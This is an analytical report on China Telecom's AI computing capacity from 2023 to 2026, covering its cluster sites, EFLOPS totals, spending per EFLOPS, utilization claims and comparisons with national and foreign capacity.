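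Even good independent benchmark scores would be weak evidence of how well the cluster ran, because a slow or unreliable cluster can produce the same model as a fast one given more time. Data and training methods also affect scores greatly. TeleChat2-115B and TeleChat2.5-115B have the same size and architecture and were trained on the same cluster, but the first scored 72 on MATH500 and the second scored 87. The improvement came from further training on specialized data and from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers.

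Good scores do make it unlikely that the hardware or software was getting the arithmetic badly wrong, which is a risk when moving to a new type of chip. Before one large mixture-of-experts run, Liu and colleagues found that the same model learned differently on two hardware platforms. The first predictions matched, but the results diverged once the software began updating the parameters. The engineers found that the software was inconsistently applying weight decay, a routine step that keeps parameters from growing too large. After they fixed this, the results matched on both platforms.

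## How much AI computing capacity does China Telecom have?

By its own count, China Telecom owned 70.8 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity in June 2026. Capacity that other owners had connected to its Xirang platform brought the total to over 118.8 EFLOPS. The self-owned part was about 3% of national capacity at the time. If the 10,000 cards at Lingang are Ascend 910Bs, they supply about 3 of the 70.8 EFLOPS. The company has published little about where the rest is or which chips supply it.

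### The sites outside Lingang

China Telecom puts its largest clusters in regions where AI developers work. Its two early 10,000-card pools are in Shanghai and in Wuqing, a district of Tianjin on the Beijing side of the city. The Wuqing pool is almost certainly the one Tianyi Cloud calls its Beijing pool. China Telecom's *2024 Interim Results* (2024), a set of slides for investors, lists both pools as complete by August 2024.

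China Telecom's main southern site is in Shaoguan, in northern Guangdong, and serves Guangzhou, Shenzhen and the rest of the Greater Bay Area. A cluster of 10,000 Zhenwu chips opened there in April 2026, with a stated plan to expand it to 100,000. Alibaba, one of China Telecom's main competitors in cloud computing, designed the chips. The region already had supernodes eight months before the cluster opened, according to China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2025* (2025).

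The centers in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and Ningxia are far from most customers but close to cheap, clean power. They are part of a national program, "East-to-West Computing Resource Transfer", that moves data center work inland from the crowded coast. Each of the three regions had more than 1,000 GPUs for training by the end of 2023, according to China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*. The company's two national storage centers are also in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou. In Ningxia, China Telecom has built what it calls the country's first large project to supply a data center directly with green power. The company says renewable sources now provide over 80% of the electricity for its new data centers at the national hubs.

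For answering users' questions, where a nearby site responds sooner, China Telecom had set up pools in 31 provinces by mid-2024.

In mid-2026 China Telecom reported having four "heterogeneous" clusters of 10,000 GPUs each but did not name them. Lingang, Wuqing and Shaoguan are obvious candidates for three of them. The fourth could be the Greater Bay Area supernodes or the company's cluster in Wuhan. "Heterogeneous" may mean that each cluster mixes several types of chip, or only that the four clusters differ from one another.

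These clusters supply less than half of the company's capacity. Four clusters of Ascend 910Bs would total about 13 EFLOPS, and even four clusters of the faster 910C would total 31 EFLOPS. At the end of 2024, the two 10,000-card pools would have supplied about 6.4 of the 35 EFLOPS reported, and 1,000-card pools in the five provinces China Telecom named would have added 1.6. The remaining 27 EFLOPS would take about 84,000 cards as fast as the 910B. Some of these were probably in the provincial pools, and some may have been faster Nvidia cards, but the company has not published a breakdown.

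### Self-owned and accessed capacity

China Telecom has reported its own capacity every six months since the end of 2023. The table gives the figures in EFLOPS. Accessed capacity is calculated by subtraction, except for mid-2024, when the company reported own and accessed capacity separately.

| Date | Self-owned | Self-owned plus accessed | Accessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 11.0 | Not given | Not given |
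| Mid-2024 | 21 | 43 | 22 |
| End of 2024 | 35 | 62 | 27 |
| Mid-2025 | 43 | 77 | 34 |
| End of 2025 | 46 | 91 | About 45 |
| Mid-2026 | 70.8 | Over 118.8 | Over 48 |

Self-owned capacity accounted for most of the growth in early 2026, rising by 24.8 EFLOPS while the total rose by 27.8. However, the starting figure for self-owned capacity, 46 EFLOPS, was for the end of 2025, while China Telecom gave the starting total of 91 EFLOPS "as of now" in its March 2026 announcement. That total may already include cards switched on between January and March, which would make the self-owned share of the later growth smaller than it looks.

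Comparing June 2025 with June 2026 avoids this problem. Over that year, total capacity grew by 41.8 EFLOPS, of which 27.8, or two-thirds, was self-owned. The mid-2025 total may include ordinary servers, because the company described it only as "computing power". Those servers had only 4.1 EFLOPS at the end of 2023, too little to affect the comparison much.

Accessed capacity is a looser category. *中国电信2026年半年报* (Zhang, 2026) describes the 118.8 EFLOPS as capacity that Xirang manages (纳管). China Telecom didn't pay for these machines and may not be able to use all of them at once. Their owners presumably report them too, so adding China Telecom's larger total to its partners' totals would count the same cards twice. China Telecom had 39 such partners in mid-2024 and 50 by the end of the year.

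Figures from February 2025 put China Telecom's self-owned capacity at 22 EFLOPS and third-party capacity at 27. The 27 matches the accessed capacity for the end of 2024, but self-owned capacity was 35 EFLOPS by then. Most likely, someone combined a new third-party figure with an old self-owned one, since the company had 21 EFLOPS of its own in mid-2024. The 22 could also be the partners' figure from the August 2024 slides, moved to the wrong column. In either case, the February figures aren't evidence that China Telecom's own capacity shrank.

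### The 2024 target and the money spent

When it reported its 2023 results in March 2024, China Telecom aimed to add at least 10 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity that year, for a total of at least 21, according to a broker's note on the online investment platform Futu. It reached 21 EFLOPS by the middle of the year and 35 by the end. The increase of 24 EFLOPS was more than twice the minimum target.

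China Telecom's target was ambitious compared with China Mobile's. China Securities Journal (2024) reported that China Mobile, the larger carrier, planned to add at least 7 EFLOPS in 2024 and reach 17 EFLOPS. China Mobile also budgeted more, with RMB 47.5 billion for computing power against China Telecom's planned RMB 18 billion for cloud and computing, though the budgets may not cover the same things.

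China Telecom's known purchases could account for much of the early growth. In 2023 it sought bids for 4,175 AI servers, which would hold about 33,400 cards at eight per server. At 320 teraflops each, those cards would supply 10.7 EFLOPS, close to the 10 EFLOPS it added in the first half of 2024. The same purchase plan included 1,182 switches for InfiniBand, a type of network that Nvidia dominates, so China Telecom probably wanted Nvidia cards in some of the servers. Those cards would each have supplied more capacity, if they arrived before the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023.

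China Telecom's total capital spending has fallen every year since 2023, from RMB 98.8 billion that year to RMB 93.5 billion in 2024 and RMB 80.4 billion in 2025. The company planned to spend RMB 73 billion in 2026, with 35% of it, or about RMB 25.6 billion, going to computing power, up from RMB 20.1 billion in 2025. It spent RMB 32.4 billion in total in the first half of 2026.

Set against the capacity added, these budgets look odd at first:

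| Period | Computing budget, RMB billion | EFLOPS added | RMB billion per EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18 (planned) | 24 | 0.75 |
| 2025 | 20.1 | 11 | 1.83 |
| First half of 2026 | 11.3 (if 35% of spending) | 24.8 | 0.46 |

The fourfold fall in cost within months may be due to timing, since some of the equipment the company paid for in 2025 may have gone into service in 2026. If so, the two periods should be combined, which gives a cost of RMB 0.88 billion per EFLOPS, not far from the 2024 figure. The fall could also mean that the company had started to count in a lower-precision format, but timing is a simpler explanation. These comparisons are rough because the budgets cover more than AI cards.

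The price cap on the November 2026 supernode tender is slightly higher than the computing budget for the whole year, so much of the tender spending will probably fall in 2027 or later.

In December 2026, China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, announced gigawatt-scale computing parks. The company already had over 3.2 gigawatts of rack capacity at the end of 2025. If all 70.8 EFLOPS came from 910B-class cards, at 10 kilowatts per eight-card server, they would draw about 280 megawatts, less than a tenth of that rack capacity. Rack power therefore doesn't seem to limit the company's AI capacity, although many older racks can't power or cool AI servers.

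### What the totals leave out

China Telecom gave a number format only in its 2023 announcement, where it stated in a footnote that it calculated intelligent computing in FP16 and general computing in FP32, a 32-bit format. A year later, it used a footnote to spell out what FLOPS stands for but named no format, and it gave none for its 2025 and mid-2026 totals either. The company may have kept the same method, and the steady cost per EFLOPS is weak evidence that it did. But if some of the newer capacity is measured in FP8 or INT8, that part could be overstated by a factor of about two.

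The company also doesn't break down its total by chip maker, so the share that comes from domestic chips is unknown. Shanghai's 2027 targets can't be used to estimate that share, because they apply to every operator in one city, while China Telecom's total covers the whole country.

China's AI computing capacity was 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026. China Telecom owned 70.8 EFLOPS, or 3.2% of that, and its share was 5.4% including capacity it accessed but did not own. The 3.2% share is the better measure of the company's size, provided the national and company figures both use FP16.

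The same comparison for 2024 gives an implausible result. China Telecom's 35 EFLOPS would have been 39% of the 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing that China Daily reported for the whole country, and national capacity would have had to grow 24-fold in the following 18 months. The 90 EFLOPS figure was very likely measured in a higher-precision format, such as FP32, in which AI cards are much slower. Forecasts from that time were also too low. In April 2024, China Securities Journal cited the market researcher IDC's estimate of 1,117 EFLOPS for 2027, about half of what China already had in mid-2026.

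### How much of the capacity is in use

China Telecom put the utilization of its intelligent computing at 94% in mid-2026, while the national figure was 71.4%. The company didn't define its percentage, so the gap may reflect different methods as much as different demand.

"Utilization" can mean the share of cards that customers have rented or the share of time that the cards spend running jobs. China Unicom, the third state carrier, reported over 74% for its data center cabinets, which measures how full its buildings are. Model FLOPs utilization is a different measure, the share of the cards' theoretical peak that goes to useful work. It was only about 34% when TeleAI trained TeleChat2 on thousands of cards. If customers kept 94% of the cards busy with similar jobs, the useful work would be about 32% of the theoretical peak.

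The 94% is most likely the share of available cards that customers or the company's own teams have reserved. Self-owned capacity had grown by more than half in six months, and new clusters usually take time to fill. A rate this high is easier to reach if the company counts a card as used from the day a contract starts, or excludes cards that aren't yet on sale.

Revenue is a better sign of demand. China Telecom reported that revenue from intelligent computing rose 95% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Its average self-owned capacity, taking the midpoint of each half-year, rose by about 50%. Revenue per EFLOPS of self-owned capacity therefore rose by about 30%, which would be hard with many idle cards. Higher prices or more sales of accessed capacity could also have contributed.

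In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. Many of the centers had been speculative projects by investors with little experience of AI, and demand was moving from training to answering users' questions. This criticism applies more to the owners of small centers than to a carrier with its own customers, but it is relevant to accessed capacity. Owners with idle cards have the most reason to connect them to Xirang, so a large accessed total can be a sign of weak demand elsewhere.

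Another problem is that China Telecom's capacity is scattered. To connect its sites, the company has tested a network that loses no data over long distances, using sites more than 100 kilometers apart. The half-millisecond delay at that distance could be acceptable for a job if the sites exchanged data only a few times per step, so the method may work for neighboring cities, but it is much less promising for joining Guizhou to Shanghai.

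### Outside estimates and larger clusters

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used for AI, keeps a public dataset of large clusters worldwide. It rates each cluster's existence as confirmed, likely or unlikely, which helps readers tell working clusters from announced ones. For Chinese clusters, it removes the names and rounds the figures to one significant digit. It probably does this to protect its sources, since Chinese owners might publish less if foreign governments used their announcements to identify them.

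This makes the dataset a poor check on any single Chinese site. It lists a 10,000-card cluster and a 14,000-card cluster at the same rounded size, both without names. The dataset is more useful for comparing countries. In March 2025, China had about 15% of the computing power in the dataset and the United States about 75%, although the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

In FP16, China Telecom's total of 70.8 EFLOPS equals the peak speed of about 72,000 Nvidia H100s. The American company xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia GPUs of that generation or newer at its Memphis site in 2025, which was more capacity than all of China Telecom had a year later.

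Clusters of 10,000 cards were unusual in China when Lingang opened but are now common. Shenzhen's 14,000 Ascend 910Cs have more than three times the FP16 peak of 10,000 910Bs. Sugon's Dawning 8000 has 100,000 cards, though Sugon's exhibit in July 2026 doesn't show how well a single training job runs across all of them. If the Shaoguan cluster reaches its planned 100,000 chips, China Telecom will have a site of the same size.
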